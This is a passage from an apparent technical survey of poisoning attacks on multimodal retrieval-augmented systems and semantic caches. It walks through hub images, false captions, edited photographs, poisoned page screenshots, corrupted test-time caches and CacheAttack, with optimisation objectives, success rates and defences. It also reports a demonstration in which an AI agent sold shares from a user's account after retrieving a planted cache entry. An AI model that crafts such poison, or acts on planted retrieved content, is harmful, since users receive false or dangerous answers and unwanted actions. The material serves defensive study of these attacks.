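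These hubs had not even been designed to pass the defence. A bank with many queries on the targeted subject might do better, but the operator would need such queries for every subject an attacker could choose, and would need to compare them with every entry. The operator also has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds an entry, or a new hub will go uncorrected until the next update. A variant over 100 times faster was weaker even against universal hubs, which still reached the top ten for 45% of captions.

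Altering the pictures before encoding them also has drawbacks. Common changes such as JPEG compression and blurring reduced the rate at which the correct picture ranked first by 14.1% on average. When the attacker included such changes in the optimisation, the hub still ranked first for 24.6% of captions. Another approach is to train the retriever itself. *DSPrompt* (2026) adds a small set of trained vectors to the encoder, which reduced both how often poisoned items were retrieved and how often attacks succeeded across three families of attack.

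### Disabling a whole question-answering system

Ha and colleagues applied the same idea to a complete system with a retriever, a reranker and a generator. Their global attack is untargeted, so the item needs no false statement about a particular subject. For the questions q₁ to qₙ, the attacker looks for

the δ that maximises Σ cos(E_image(x + δ), E_text(qᵢ))

with x as the starting picture and δ as the change to its pixels. This is the hub objective in another form. By the equation at the start of this section, the sum equals n times u · c, so the picture that maximises it is also the one closest in direction to the centre of the questions. Computing the centre first saves work but doesn't change the target.

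In one version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and inserts five poisoned pairs to be retrieved for every question. The reranker chooses from five candidates, so if the poisoned pictures fill all five places, it can only choose a poisoned one. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the reranker works.

In the other version, the attacker inserts a single pair. At least four of the five retrieved candidates are therefore unpoisoned, so the poisoned picture must also be selected by the reranker and make the generator give a useless reply. The attacker optimises the picture jointly against the retriever, reranker and generator, which requires the parameters of all three. Few outsiders would have these unless the operator had built the whole system from public models.

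The paper's headline result, that the global attack reduces accuracy to 0%, holds for WebQA, but on MultimodalQA the system still answered some questions correctly. Ha and colleagues had also chosen questions that models failed without retrieval, which makes a very low score less surprising. The attack took away the benefit of retrieval, but the result doesn't show that it would also prevent a model from answering questions it can answer from memory.

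### Covering a medical store without knowing the questions

An attacker who can't predict the queries may still know roughly what the store contains. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented at ACL 2026, describes M3Att, an attack that relies on this knowledge. In the systems it targets, a user submits a medical image, the retriever finds similar stored images, and the generator reads their reports or labels.

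Medical images of one type look much alike, so many stored chest X-rays lie close to any new one, and a single poisoned image can't easily outrank them all. But the images also form clusters, and new patients' images will mostly fall into the same ones. The attacker takes a sample of images like those in the store, sorts it into 40 clusters and computes a central point for each from the 50 images nearest the middle. For each cluster, the attacker then picks an image that already lies near the central point and optimises its pixels to bring it closer. This produces 40 poisoned images, which made up less than 1% of the store in every test.

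A model with medical knowledge may also reject text that contains an obvious error, so the attacker has a language model rewrite each report to be wrong but plausible. The rewritten report misstates how serious a finding is, which of several similar diseases it suggests, or how urgently the patient needs attention. Two doctoral students in medicine found these reports hard to tell apart from genuine ones.

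The researchers tested the attack on two collections of chest X-rays, IU-XRay and MIMIC-CXR, and three of tissue images, CRC100k, MHIST and PCam. The retrievers were CLIP, SigLIP and BGE-VL, another image-text encoder. On IU-XRay with CLIP, a poisoned image ranked first for 33% of queries, in the top three for 61% and in the top five for 76%. Forty ordinary images would make up under 1% of the store, so one of them would rank first for about 1% of queries or less. Most of the simple filters they tried hardly changed the attack's rates.

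The attack reaches many queries because it inserts many images. Its 40 poisoned images together reached 76% of queries, an average of about 2% each if every affected query retrieved only one of them. In one example, optimisation raised the share of queries that retrieved a particular image from 0.01% to 5%, still far below the 85% reached by a universal hub.

The inserted item affected the final answers much less than it affected retrieval. Performance fell by 8.78% on average across all tasks and five generators when only the top-ranked entry was used. The table shows some results for GPT-5 with SigLIP as the retriever, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

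| Task | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions on chest X-rays (IU-XRay) | 92 | 91 |
| Classifying tissue (CRC100k) | 95 | 86 |
| Classifying tissue (MHIST) | 67 | 55 |

The average is small partly because most queries didn't rank a poisoned image first, and partly because models can sometimes answer correctly without the retrieved evidence. When a poisoned image did rank first, GPT-5 still scored 87 on the yes/no questions about chest X-rays, compared with 88 without retrieval. On PCam, where the task is to detect tumour tissue, it scored 1, compared with 13 without retrieval. The poison did the most harm where the model was weak on its own, which is also where an operator has the most reason to add retrieval.

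An attacker using M3Att doesn't need to know the queries but does have to obtain a representative sample of the store, for example by getting the system to reveal retrieved material. Without the encoder's parameters, the attacker also has to test many slightly altered images and observe how their similarity scores change. In the experiments, this took about 4.4 minutes per image, or about three hours for all 40, and the results were close to those with full access to the encoder.

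### Reach, access and transfer

Universal hubs work less well when the attacker lacks the encoder's parameters. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tried two attacks that don't need them on MS COCO. In the first, they optimised the hub image on three encoders and tested it on a fourth. In the second, they sent the target encoder 100,000 queries and improved the image by trial and error. The table shows how often the hub ranked first.

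| Encoder attacked | Parameters known | Optimised on three other encoders | 100,000 trial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT version | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 version | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

Two of the transfer figures are high because ImageBind took its image encoder from the ViT version of OpenCLIP, so when the researchers attacked either model, they had used the other in the optimisation. The hub almost never ranked first against the two encoders that had no such close relative.

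Ha and colleagues also found that pictures from their global attack transferred poorly to other retrievers, while those from their localized attack transferred well. In systems that store page images, *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) likewise found that attacks on all queries at once failed when the attacker had no access to the models. Unlike a picture made for one question, a universal hub doesn't show what the queries are about, so its rank depends entirely on pixel changes that exploit one encoder. A different encoder may rank the same picture no higher than ordinary ones.

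Aiming at a narrower subject doesn't solve this problem by itself. Cluster-based hubs made on ImageBind still ranked first for all their intended captions on the related OpenCLIP encoder, but transfer between other pairs of encoders was much weaker. These hubs started from random photographs. An attacker who started from a picture of the chosen subject would have less choice over what the picture shows, but the hub might keep some of its high rank on an unfamiliar encoder.

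Trial and error worked far better for M3Att than for universal hubs. This may be because M3Att moves an X-ray's embedding a short distance towards those of other X-rays, while a universal hub's embedding has to move from the images to the texts.

The attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the queries. Universal hubs made from captions of video clips ranked first for 36% of the MS COCO captions, compared with 11% for hubs made from descriptions of sounds and 5% for hubs made from descriptions of birds. The attacker in these tests still knew the encoder's parameters.

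An unusual encoder therefore protects a store better against universal hubs than against items aimed at one question. But many operators use one of a few public encoders, and an attacker can optimise a picture on several of them at once.

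## Poison carried by the picture alone or the text alone

An attacker may need to falsify only the picture or only the text of an entry. Which one depends on what the retriever compares with the query and what the generator reads. A tool that looks for signs of image editing won't catch a false caption on a genuine photograph, and a fact-checking program that reads only text can't examine an edited photograph stored with no text.

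### A false caption for a genuine picture

MM-MEPA, the attack in *Hidden in the Metadata*, changes only the text of an entry. In one example, a user asks what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing. The attacker gives a picture of her a caption that describes the earrings as studs. No other caption mentions earrings, so the false one is the only text that answers the question, and the system repeats it.

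The user's question is text, and an entry's score combines its picture and its caption:

score = α (question · picture) + (1 − α) (question · caption)

Picture similarity has a weight α between 0 and 1, and caption similarity has a weight of 1 − α. Suppose α is 0.5, and the genuine entry has a picture similarity of 0.30 and a caption similarity of 0.60, for a score of 0.45. A poisoned entry with the same picture and a caption similarity of 0.70 scores 0.50, so it ranks higher because of its caption alone. If α is 1, as in the system that Ha and colleagues attacked, the caption doesn't count and both entries tie at 0.30, which is one reason false captions failed there.

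A caption that merely repeated the question would score well but might have little to do with the picture, and an operator could reject entries whose two parts don't match. MM-MEPA therefore looks for

the caption t that maximises cos(E(q), E(t)), with cos(E(x), E(t)) ≥ τ

where q is the question, x the unchanged picture and τ the lowest acceptable similarity between picture and caption. An equivalent way to handle the trade-off is to look for the caption closest to E(q) + λE(x). With λ at 0 only the question matters, and a larger λ pulls the caption towards a description of the picture.

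A caption has to remain readable, so the attacker can't adjust it in tiny steps as they can with pixels. They use a language model to write several candidates, each stating a plausible wrong answer. The attacker discards those with similarity below τ and keeps the one closest to the question. The threat model gives the attacker no access to the retriever, so they would have to compute these similarities with a public encoder instead.

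The researchers added one poisoned caption per question and left the genuine entries in place. They tested 230 questions from MultimodalQA, where the generator read one entry, and 2,511 from WebQA, where it read two. The retrievers were CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, another encoder for images and text. The generators were BLIP-2 and LLaVA, two older vision-language models.

| Retriever | MultimodalQA: poison retrieved | MultimodalQA: success with BLIP-2 / LLaVA | WebQA: poison retrieved | WebQA: success with BLIP-2 / LLaVA |
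|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.4% | 50.0% / 40.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% / 52.4% |
| FLAVA | 38.3% | 48.0% / 36.6% | 89.1% | 63.9% / 51.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.5% | 53.0% / 40.1% | 94.1% | 66.7% / 54.7% |
| SigLIP | 86.5% | 91.6% / 73.3% | 11.4% | 25.4% / 24.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 91% comes from SigLIP on MultimodalQA. Even before the attack, SigLIP returned the correct entry for only 15.2% of the questions, compared with more than 96% for CLIP and OpenCLIP. With the three retrievers that worked reasonably well, the attack succeeded for between 37% and 53% of the MultimodalQA questions.

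Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared word for word in the poisoned caption, so a name mentioned in passing could count. This explains how the success rate can exceed the rate at which the poison was retrieved, as it does for SigLIP on WebQA. The measure may also raise the success rate for BLIP-2 if it gives shorter answers, which are more likely to appear in a caption.

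The fall in correct answers doesn't depend on that measure. On WebQA, accuracy with CLIP and BLIP-2 fell from 36.0% to 5.8%. The genuine entry was still in the top two for 52.8% of questions and the poisoned one for 89.1%, so the generator received both for at least 42% of questions. Even if every correct answer came from those questions, BLIP-2 answered at most about one in seven of them correctly, so supplying the genuine picture with its true caption did little to counteract the false one.

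The scoring formula explains how a false caption can outrank a true one, but it does not fully explain why MM-MEPA succeeded where the earlier attack failed. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, the retriever returned MM-MEPA's entries 40% of the time, close to the 43% that Ha and colleagues found for false captions on copied pictures. Yet MM-MEPA's success rate against LLaVA was 40%, compared with about 5% for the earlier attack. One likely reason is that MM-MEPA's captions fit the pictures they accompany, while the earlier captions described a different, false picture and so contradicted the image given to the generator. The looser definition of success may account for some of the remaining difference.

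Rewording the questions made little difference. With OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, the attack's success rate on WebQA fell from 66.7% to 62.9%. A caption written for one wording can therefore work for others, so the attacker may not need to know exactly what the user will type.

### A false detail in the picture

A false caption is useless if the generator never receives captions, as in both systems that Liang and colleagues attacked. Their attack puts the false evidence in the picture itself.

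The attacker starts with a genuine photograph that answers the question. A vision-language model finds the smallest change that would make the wrong answer true, an image-editing program makes the change, and the vision-language model checks the result. The process ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the first attempt passed the check for 73% of the questions.

Because the edit is small, it barely changes the picture's embedding. In a sample of 180 pictures, the cosine distance between the original and edited versions was below 0.2 in 98.9% of cases. Automatic captions also tend to omit the edit. A model captioning a photograph of a rooster attends to the whole bird, and focuses on the feet only when asked how many toes it has. The distance between the captions of the original and edited versions was below 0.2 in 88.3% of cases.

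Better retrieval helps this attacker because the poisoned picture really is relevant to the question. In a store of 30,000 COCO photographs, the poisoned picture ranked first for 79.8% of questions when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the captions, but for 57.2% when the weaker Llama 4 Scout did.

In stores of 30,000 entries, the complete attack succeeded for 40.16% to 65.40% of the questions for which the editing worked. An attacker who gave up after one failed edit would succeed for about 29% to 48% of all questions.

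The test stores also made the attack easier because they contained only the poisoned picture and everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, another public collection. A store meant to answer questions about a certain pub or species of bird would normally contain genuine pictures of it. The generator received only the top-ranked picture, and the edited picture is nearly as close to the question as its original, so a genuine picture might often rank first instead.

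### Which edits work

The researchers sorted the edits into nine types and tested 140 pictures of each. The table shows how often six generators, given the poisoned picture directly, produced the attacker's answer.

| Type of edit | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A pub's red downspouts become black | 86.9% |
| Replacement | Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book | 83.0% |
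| Sign | The main sign in a street shows a different name | 78.6% |
| Surface | A spiral on a mantis's back becomes a star | 76.3% |
| Person | Three medallists have facial hair instead of two | 74.0% |
| Shape | A bird's tail becomes shorter than its body | 59.2% |
| Scene | Spotlights shine on an arch from above instead of from its base | 58.7% |
| Count | A coin has an even number of stars instead of an odd number | 58.0% |
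| Layout | A station clock moves from the middle to the far left | 53.9% |

The most successful edits change something a model can easily see, such as a colour. Edits that a model can notice only by counting or judging positions work less well, probably because models are worse at these tasks and sometimes miss the change. Some of the successes may also be luck, since a model that couldn't count the stars on the coin would still have an even chance of giving the attacker's answer.

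When a model had answered a question correctly without a picture, the poisoned picture still led it to the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases on average. The other averages that Liang and colleagues report imply a rate of about 77% for the remaining questions. This difference of about 15 percentage points is less than half that between colour and layout edits, so a model's ability to see the false detail seems to have mattered more than whether it already knew the answer.

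This is weaker evidence that models trust pictures over their own knowledge than it first appears. The models had instructions to base their answers on the retrieved image, so a model that repeated what it saw was following them. The test doesn't show how often a model would object if invited to. Some of the correct answers without a picture must also have been guesses, especially on questions with two possible answers, and a guess gives a model no reason to doubt the picture.

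A model that gave less weight to retrieved pictures would also lose some of the benefit of retrieval, since genuine pictures raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%. An operator can't simply tell the model to prefer its own knowledge, because the system retrieves pictures to supply details the model doesn't reliably know.

### Poisoned pages

Reports and manuals often contain charts and tables that are hard to convert into plain text. Some systems therefore store a screenshot of every page, search the screenshots by embedding, and pass the best matches to a vision-language model. The page's text is then part of the picture, so there is no separate caption to check.

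*One Pic is All it Takes* attacks these systems by inserting one page with faint changes to its pixels, at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. The attacker starts from a page that is irrelevant to every query, so the pixel changes have to achieve both retrieval and the false answer. The objective combines a loss for each:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_G L_G

L_R = Σ S(q⁻, p) − Σ S(q⁺, p)

L_G = Σ CE(G(q⁺, p), a⁺) + Σ CE(G(q⁻, p), a⁻)

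Here p is the poisoned page, S is the similarity, and G is the generator, which may also receive other pages. The queries q⁺ are the targeted ones and a⁺ are the attacker's answers to them, while q⁻ and a⁻ are all other queries and their correct answers. The cross-entropy CE is small when G assigns a high probability to the given answer. Reducing L_R makes the page more similar to the targeted queries and less similar to the rest. Reducing L_G makes G answer the targeted queries falsely and the others correctly, which helps hide the attack.

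A targeted attack aims at one query or a few. A universal attack tries to make the system refuse to answer every query, so the terms for other queries drop out. The researchers tested both on 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence, with CLIP and two newer retrievers, GME and ColPali, built for tasks that include document search. The table shows how often the poisoned page ranked first when the attacker knew the parameters of both the retriever and the generator. The ranges cover three generators, each with two to four billion parameters.

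| Aim | CLIP | GME | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 100% | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| Two queries, a different answer to each | 100% | 40–50% | 50–60% |
| Five related queries, the same answer to all | 80–88% | 20–24% | 12–20% |
| All queries | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is based on one query and five starting pages, so 60% means three runs out of five. On a second collection, of restaurants' sustainability reports, a page aimed at one query ranked first in every run with all three retrievers. The differences in the first row are therefore too uncertain to rank the retrievers. The zeros in the last row are more informative because they come from many queries that the attacker had not used in the optimisation. The second collection gave similar results, with at most 5%.

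The universal attack failed on the newer retrievers because they didn't rank the page first. When the researchers gave the page directly to the generators, most produced the attacker's refusal almost word for word.

Attackers without access to the models did much worse. Universal pages optimised on other models, or drawn by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, never reached the top five results. The only partial success came from optimising a page on a group of models that included the victim's own. That page ranked first for 7% of queries with CLIP and for none with the other two models.

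For a single query, the pages made by image generators came closer to working, but each generator did well at only one of the attack's two steps, getting the image retrieved and steering the answer. Gemini's images ranked first in every run with CLIP and GME, but the resulting answers were no closer to the attacker's than those from attacks that had failed completely. GPT-5's images often produced answers close to the attacker's, but ranked first in only 20% to 40% of runs. An attacker with some way to test the images could make many and keep the best.

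### Defences against poisoned pages

The researchers also tested three defences against attackers who knew the models. Having the generator read five pages instead of one stopped attacks optimised for a single page. When the attacker optimised for five pages, the attack partly recovered with CLIP but stayed ineffective with GME and ColPali. The paper rightly concludes that reading more pages does not guarantee robustness, but the defence did work in these tests with the two newer retrievers.

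Another defence uses a vision-language model to judge whether the retrieved pages are relevant, and whether the answer addresses the question and agrees with the pages. Two of the three judges rejected almost all poisoned results. An attacker who included a judge in the optimisation could make it accept most of them, but this worked only against that judge. The paper takes this as evidence that judges don't make the system more robust. The same results suggest that a judge unknown to the attacker could help, if it doesn't also reject many unpoisoned answers.

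The judges' task was easy, however, because the poisoned page was unrelated to the question. An edited photograph like those made by Liang and colleagues could pass all three checks, because it is relevant to the question and the false answer matches what it shows.

Rewording the query had almost no effect on the attacks. The one clear exception was ColPali, where a page aimed at a single query ranked first in one of five runs, down from three.

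### Why some retrievers resist

An earlier paper, *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025), also found ColPali harder to poison than DSE, but not for every goal. DSE represents each page by a single vector. The researchers optimised one screenshot on a large set of training questions, inserted it among 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages and tried 3,610 new questions. It reached the top ten for 41.9% of questions with DSE and 26.4% with ColPali.

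ColPali stores many vectors for each page and several for each query. Its score, called MaxSim, matches each query vector q_i with the most similar page vector p_j and adds up the results:

S(q, p) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · p_j)

To become a hub, a page therefore needs a good match for each part of each query, not just a position near the centre of the queries. Thousands of different questions contain more parts than one page can match well. Zhuang and colleagues attribute ColPali's advantage to this more complex retrieval mechanism.

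The same feature may help an attacker who targets only a few questions, because different areas of the page can match different words. When Zhuang and colleagues altered a screenshot to target ten similar, known questions, the screenshot ranked first for all ten with both retrievers, and ColPali required smaller changes to the page than DSE.

ColPali's advantage also depended on how the attacker altered the page. When the attacker changed the pixels directly, the screenshot ranked first for 10.3% of new questions with ColPali, nearly as often as with DSE (11.8%). When the attacker altered only a margin around a slightly shrunken page, the screenshot reached the top ten for 40.0% of questions with DSE and 9.9% with ColPali. The attacker had no tight limit on the changes in these tests, and the pages were visibly damaged. The larger changes probably explain why ColPali did worse here than in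 *One Pic is All it Takes*, where the changes were much fainter.

That later work tested how much of the resistance comes from MaxSim by replacing the maximum in the formula with an average. Universal pages then ranked first for 25% of queries instead of none. The scoring rule therefore matters, but it can't be the only reason for the resistance, because GME, which uses a single vector per page, also resisted the universal attack.

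GME and ColPali also have a much smaller modality gap than CLIP, so a query is usually close to its correct page. A universal page must therefore outrank a good match for every query, as a hub must when users search with a picture. Replacing CLIP with a newer retriever can thus protect a document store against a single page that disrupts every answer, but the targeted results show that a page made for one question may still rank first.

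## Caches that fill themselves from user requests

Some caches store what users submit or the answers users receive, so anyone who can send a request can add an entry. These include answer caches that many users share and some feature caches for classifying images. The attackers described so far had to edit a page or upload an item.

### How stored pictures vote

In Tip-Adapter, the cache of labelled pictures that Zhang and colleagues built for CLIP, the stored pictures vote on the class of a new one, and the system adds their votes to CLIP's own score:

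score(c) = CLIP's score for c + α Σ exp(−β(1 − sᵢ)), summed over the entries i with label c

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the new picture and entry i. β controls how quickly a vote shrinks as similarity falls, and α sets how much the votes count relative to CLIP's own score. With 16 labelled pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 image classes, the cache raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points without training. The researchers use a larger α when the task is far from what CLIP learned in training. A wrong entry can do more harm in those cases because its vote counts for more.

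Suppose β is 5, and the cache holds one wrongly labelled entry with a similarity of 0.95 to the new picture and three correctly labelled entries with a similarity of 0.70. The wrong entry's vote has a weight of exp(−5 × 0.05) = 0.78, and each correct entry's vote has a weight of exp(−5 × 0.30) = 0.22, or 0.67 for all three. The wrong label wins even though three of the four entries are correct, so guarantees that rely on counting neighbours equally don't apply. With β at 4, the correct label would win by 0.90 to 0.82, but a lower β also gives more weight to entries that have little to do with the picture.

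Winning the vote doesn't always change the classification, because CLIP's own score also counts. That score is the similarity between the picture and the class name, multiplied by 100 in the public models. With α at 2, the wrong class gains about 0.22 points on the right one, which changes the result of a two-class choice only if CLIP gave the right class a probability below about 55%. A single entry can add at most α, here 2 points, which could overturn a probability of up to 88%. Three wrong entries could add up to 6 points and overturn a probability above 99%, provided that no entries voted for the right class.

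### A cache of the model's own guesses

People supply the labels in Tip-Adapter's cache, and the cache doesn't change in use. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version, TDA, that starts with an empty cache and fills it from the pictures it receives. CLIP classifies each picture, and the system may store its embedding under the label CLIP chose, without anyone checking that label.

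Each class has room for only a few pictures, about three in the standard setting. While there is room, the system stores any picture that CLIP assigns to the class. Once the class is full, a new picture replaces the stored picture with the highest entropy, but only if the new picture's entropy is lower. Entropy measures how evenly CLIP spreads its probability over the classes, so a low value means that CLIP is confident. A second cache holds pictures about which CLIP was moderately unsure, and the system uses them as evidence against certain classes.

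There seems to be no published attack on the cache of Tip-Adapter or TDA. To poison TDA's cache, an attacker would have to send a picture that CLIP confidently assigns to the wrong class and whose embedding is close to those of the pictures the attacker wants the system to misclassify. The picture would also have to enter the wrong class's part of the cache and stay there.

An attacker may be able to meet the first two requirements together, even though the same embedding determines both the label and the position, and a picture very close to the victim's would be expected to receive the same label. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so a small change in the embedding can have a large effect on the label. Suppose the right class scores 2 points higher than the wrong one for the victim's picture, and the attacker wants the wrong class to score 5 points higher for the stored picture, which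 corresponds to a probability of about 99%. The difference of 7 points is only 0.07 in similarity. If the embeddings of the two class names have a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart, and the smallest sufficient change to the picture's embedding has a length of 0.07 / 0.63 = 0.11. The two pictures could then still have a similarity of about 0.99. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the victim's picture and can produce exactly the required embedding by changing pixels, which may not be possible in practice.

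Low-entropy replacement can remove a poisoned entry or protect it. Suppose the three entries for a class have entropies of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. A poisoned picture at 0.30 replaces the 0.40 entry, but a clean picture at 0.20 would later replace the poisoned one. If the attacker optimises the picture until its entropy is 0.01, clean pictures will rarely displace it, and the rule doesn't remove entries as they age. An attacker could also fill the class's slots with confident, correctly labelled but nearly identical pictures, which would add no useful evidence. In a class that users rarely photograph, free slots would let in even a high-entropy poisoned picture.

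The closest attack study is *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), in which the attacker mixes poisoned pictures into a stream of ordinary requests but doesn't control where in the stream they appear. An attacker on TDA would have the same kind of access. However, the models in the study adapt to incoming pictures by updating themselves rather than by storing examples, so the results don't establish how well poison would work in a cache.

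### Wrong labels without an attacker

The evidence on these caches covers only accidental errors. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models*, tracked the labels in TDA's main cache and found that the share of wrong labels fell as the system processed more pictures but always stayed above 20%. Choosing the pictures with the most confident predictions therefore still left many errors in the cache.

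TDA still improves accuracy slightly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) benchmarked more than 20 methods in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* and measured 68.4% accuracy on ImageNet with TDA, compared with 66.7% for CLIP alone. On four harder variants of ImageNet, accuracy averaged 58.5% with TDA and 57.2% without it. A cache can evidently be useful even when many of its labels are wrong. These results are little evidence about deliberate poisoning, because accidental errors occur wherever CLIP happens to be wrong, while an attacker can place several wrong entries around the same target.

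These small gains also suggest that the cache rarely changes the outcome, which would limit the damage from poison. Newer designs give the cache more influence. In *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation*, Tamim, Alim and colleagues (2026) kept the stored pictures and labels the same and changed only the encoder that finds similar pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the cache raised accuracy by at most 0.44 points with CLIP as the search encoder and by 19.7 points with DINOv2-L, an encoder trained on images alone. They also chose how heavily to weight the votes, so the limit of 2 points per entry no longer applies. A cache that can correct so many of CLIP's answers could probably also corrupt many of them. However, the attacker would need a picture that CLIP mislabels and that DINOv2 places near the target, so one embedding would no longer meet both requirements.

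A larger cache doesn't necessarily help. Tamim and colleagues point out that the extra slots can let in a wrongly labelled picture that is closer to the query than the correctly labelled ones added with it.

Zhai and colleagues propose storing 12 pictures per class and estimating the centre and spread of each class instead of adding up individual votes. One wrong entry among 12 then shifts the average by roughly a twelfth of its distance from the others, however close it is to the victim's picture. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the cache with a running summary of each class. Both changes should reduce the effect of a single poisoned picture, but an attacker who sends many could still shift the class summaries, and there are no results for either method against a deliberate attack.

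Another option is to ask people for some of the labels. In *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) obtained true labels for 10% of the pictures and stored them. When the model is unsure about a new picture, their system reuses a stored label only if the two nearest labelled pictures agree and have an average similarity above 0.85. When built on TDA, the system raised accuracy over ten datasets from 68.1% to 72.7%. An attacker would need two matching entries and could no longer rely on CLIP to mislabel them. But clean-label poison might still work, because a person would correctly label a picture of a buzzard as a buzzard even if altered pixels placed its embedding among those of eagles. The two-neighbour rule also weakens once the labelling budget runs out, because the nearest label alone can then be enough if it is among the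 model's five most likely classes.

### Answers reused for similar questions

An answer cache reuses a stored answer when a single stored question's similarity to the new one reaches a threshold τ, with no vote among neighbours. The threshold has to be low enough to accept paraphrases, or the cache would save little work.

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on semantic caching, compare the embedding of a question to a hash, a short code that a program uses to look up data. A good cryptographic hash changes completely when the input changes slightly, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same code. Embeddings of paraphrases, however, must be close together, which helps an attacker change a text a little at a time and see whether it is getting closer to the target.

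They also derive a limit on how accurate such a cache can be. If h is the share of requests that match a stored entry, and v is the share that its answer would correctly serve, then

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − v/h

If an answer is right for 10% of requests but the cache returns it for 15%, at least a third of those matches are wrong. The same calculation gives no positive lower limit when the cache returns an answer for fewer requests than it is right for, so it doesn't prove that every such cache makes mistakes. But mistakes can be common even without an attacker. *Similarity Is Not Validity* replayed about 64,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, with a similarity threshold of 0.90, and 84% of the matches paired prompts that the benchmark did not treat as equivalent.

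CacheAttack, the attack that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, produces such mistakes deliberately. The attacker writes a request that leads the model to give a harmful answer, then uses an automated search to find extra words that move the request's embedding towards that of an ordinary question. For an attacker's request a and a victim's question v, the search looks for

the extra words that minimise 1 − sim(E(a), E(v)) + λ × perplexity(a)

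Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so the second term keeps the request from looking like gibberish. The attacker sends the finished request, and the system stores the harmful answer. Anyone who later asks the ordinary question may receive that answer.

The attacker doesn't need the parameters of the victim's encoder and can do most of the search on a public encoder. The attacker can tell from the response time whether a test request matched a stored entry, because cached answers arrive sooner. In tests with 50 ordinary questions and a threshold of 0.8, the planted entry matched the question 86.9% of the time with an answer cache and 85.8% with a semantic KV cache. In 81% and 83% of cases, respectively, the user received an answer that showed the harmful behaviour the attacker intended. On commercial services, the match rate was 80.6% for AWS and 88.3% for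 Microsoft Azure.

Words optimised on one encoder produced a match on another 50% to 87% of the time, most often when the two encoders had similar designs. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 reduced the attack's success only gradually.

The order of requests also matters. A cache normally stores an answer only when the request matches no existing entry, and the attacker's request is designed to match the victim's question. If an honest user has already asked that question, the attacker may receive the cached answer, and the system stores nothing new. The attacker has to ask first or wait until the old entry expires. The attacker's request came first in the tests, so the success rates may be too high for popular questions, which honest users are likely to have asked already.

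Poisoning can have more serious consequences when the cache serves an AI agent that acts on the answers. In one demonstration, an attacker planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. A user's later question about market news matched that entry, and the agent placed the order from the user's account.

A separate cache for each user prevents these attacks between users, because nobody receives an answer stored for someone else. It also removes much of the cache's benefit, because users can no longer share answers. A milder measure adds the same secret words to every question before embedding it, so that the attacker can't compute the exact embedding. This reduced the match rate by at most 21 percentage points. Adding the same words to two questions changes their embeddings in a similar way, so questions that were close before tend to stay close.

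### Comparing the start of a new answer

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that edited photographs) checks the answer instead of the question. The attacker controls the stored question completely but has less control over the answer, which has to be harmful and so usually differs from the correct one.

When a new question matches a stored one, a small model drafts the first 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of a new answer. The system returns the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar enough to the draft. Otherwise, the main model writes a full answer and can reuse parts of the draft.

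With the main combination of models, the defence reduced the rate at which CacheAttack entries matched their targets from 80% to zero. For an attack that repeats the victim's question and then tells the model to print something else, the rate fell from 95% to 1%. These rates count only entries in which the attacker had already obtained the harmful answer. The cache still answered 93% of harmless paraphrases, down from 100%. The average time per question was 68.6 milliseconds, or 108.5 if the main model wrote the beginning itself. The researchers estimate that the system keeps 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an ordinary cache.

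An attacker who knew about the check and optimised against it got only 4 of 200 entries past it in the more successful of two attacks. But the attacker can also delay the harmful content until after a complete ordinary answer. In a test of this approach, 17% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. In 29 of the 34 successes, the genuine answer came first and often contradicted what followed, so an attentive user might notice something wrong.

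Liang and colleagues prove that their check detects harmful answers with high probability if those answers differ clearly from the correct one and the difference appears early. The proof doesn't cover an answer that only replaces Mont Blanc with the Matterhorn.

### Looking for added text in the stored question

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (September 2026) presents a defence meant to catch such answers too. It is based on the assumption that the model would answer any honest paraphrase of the question correctly, so the attacker must have added something to get a wrong answer. The stored question then has two parts: a paraphrase, which makes it match the user's question, and added text, which changes the answer. Removing the added text should bring the stored question closer to the user's.

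The defence therefore deletes different parts of the stored question k and measures how much the similarity to the new question q can increase:

deletion gain = highest sim(E(s), E(q)) − sim(E(k), E(q)), over the shortened versions s of k

Suppose a user asks for the highest mountain in the Alps, and a stored question paraphrases this but adds words that favour the Matterhorn. If the stored question's similarity to the user's question is 0.90 with the added words and 0.96 without them, the deletion gain is 0.06. Deleting part of a legitimate paraphrase usually lowers the similarity.

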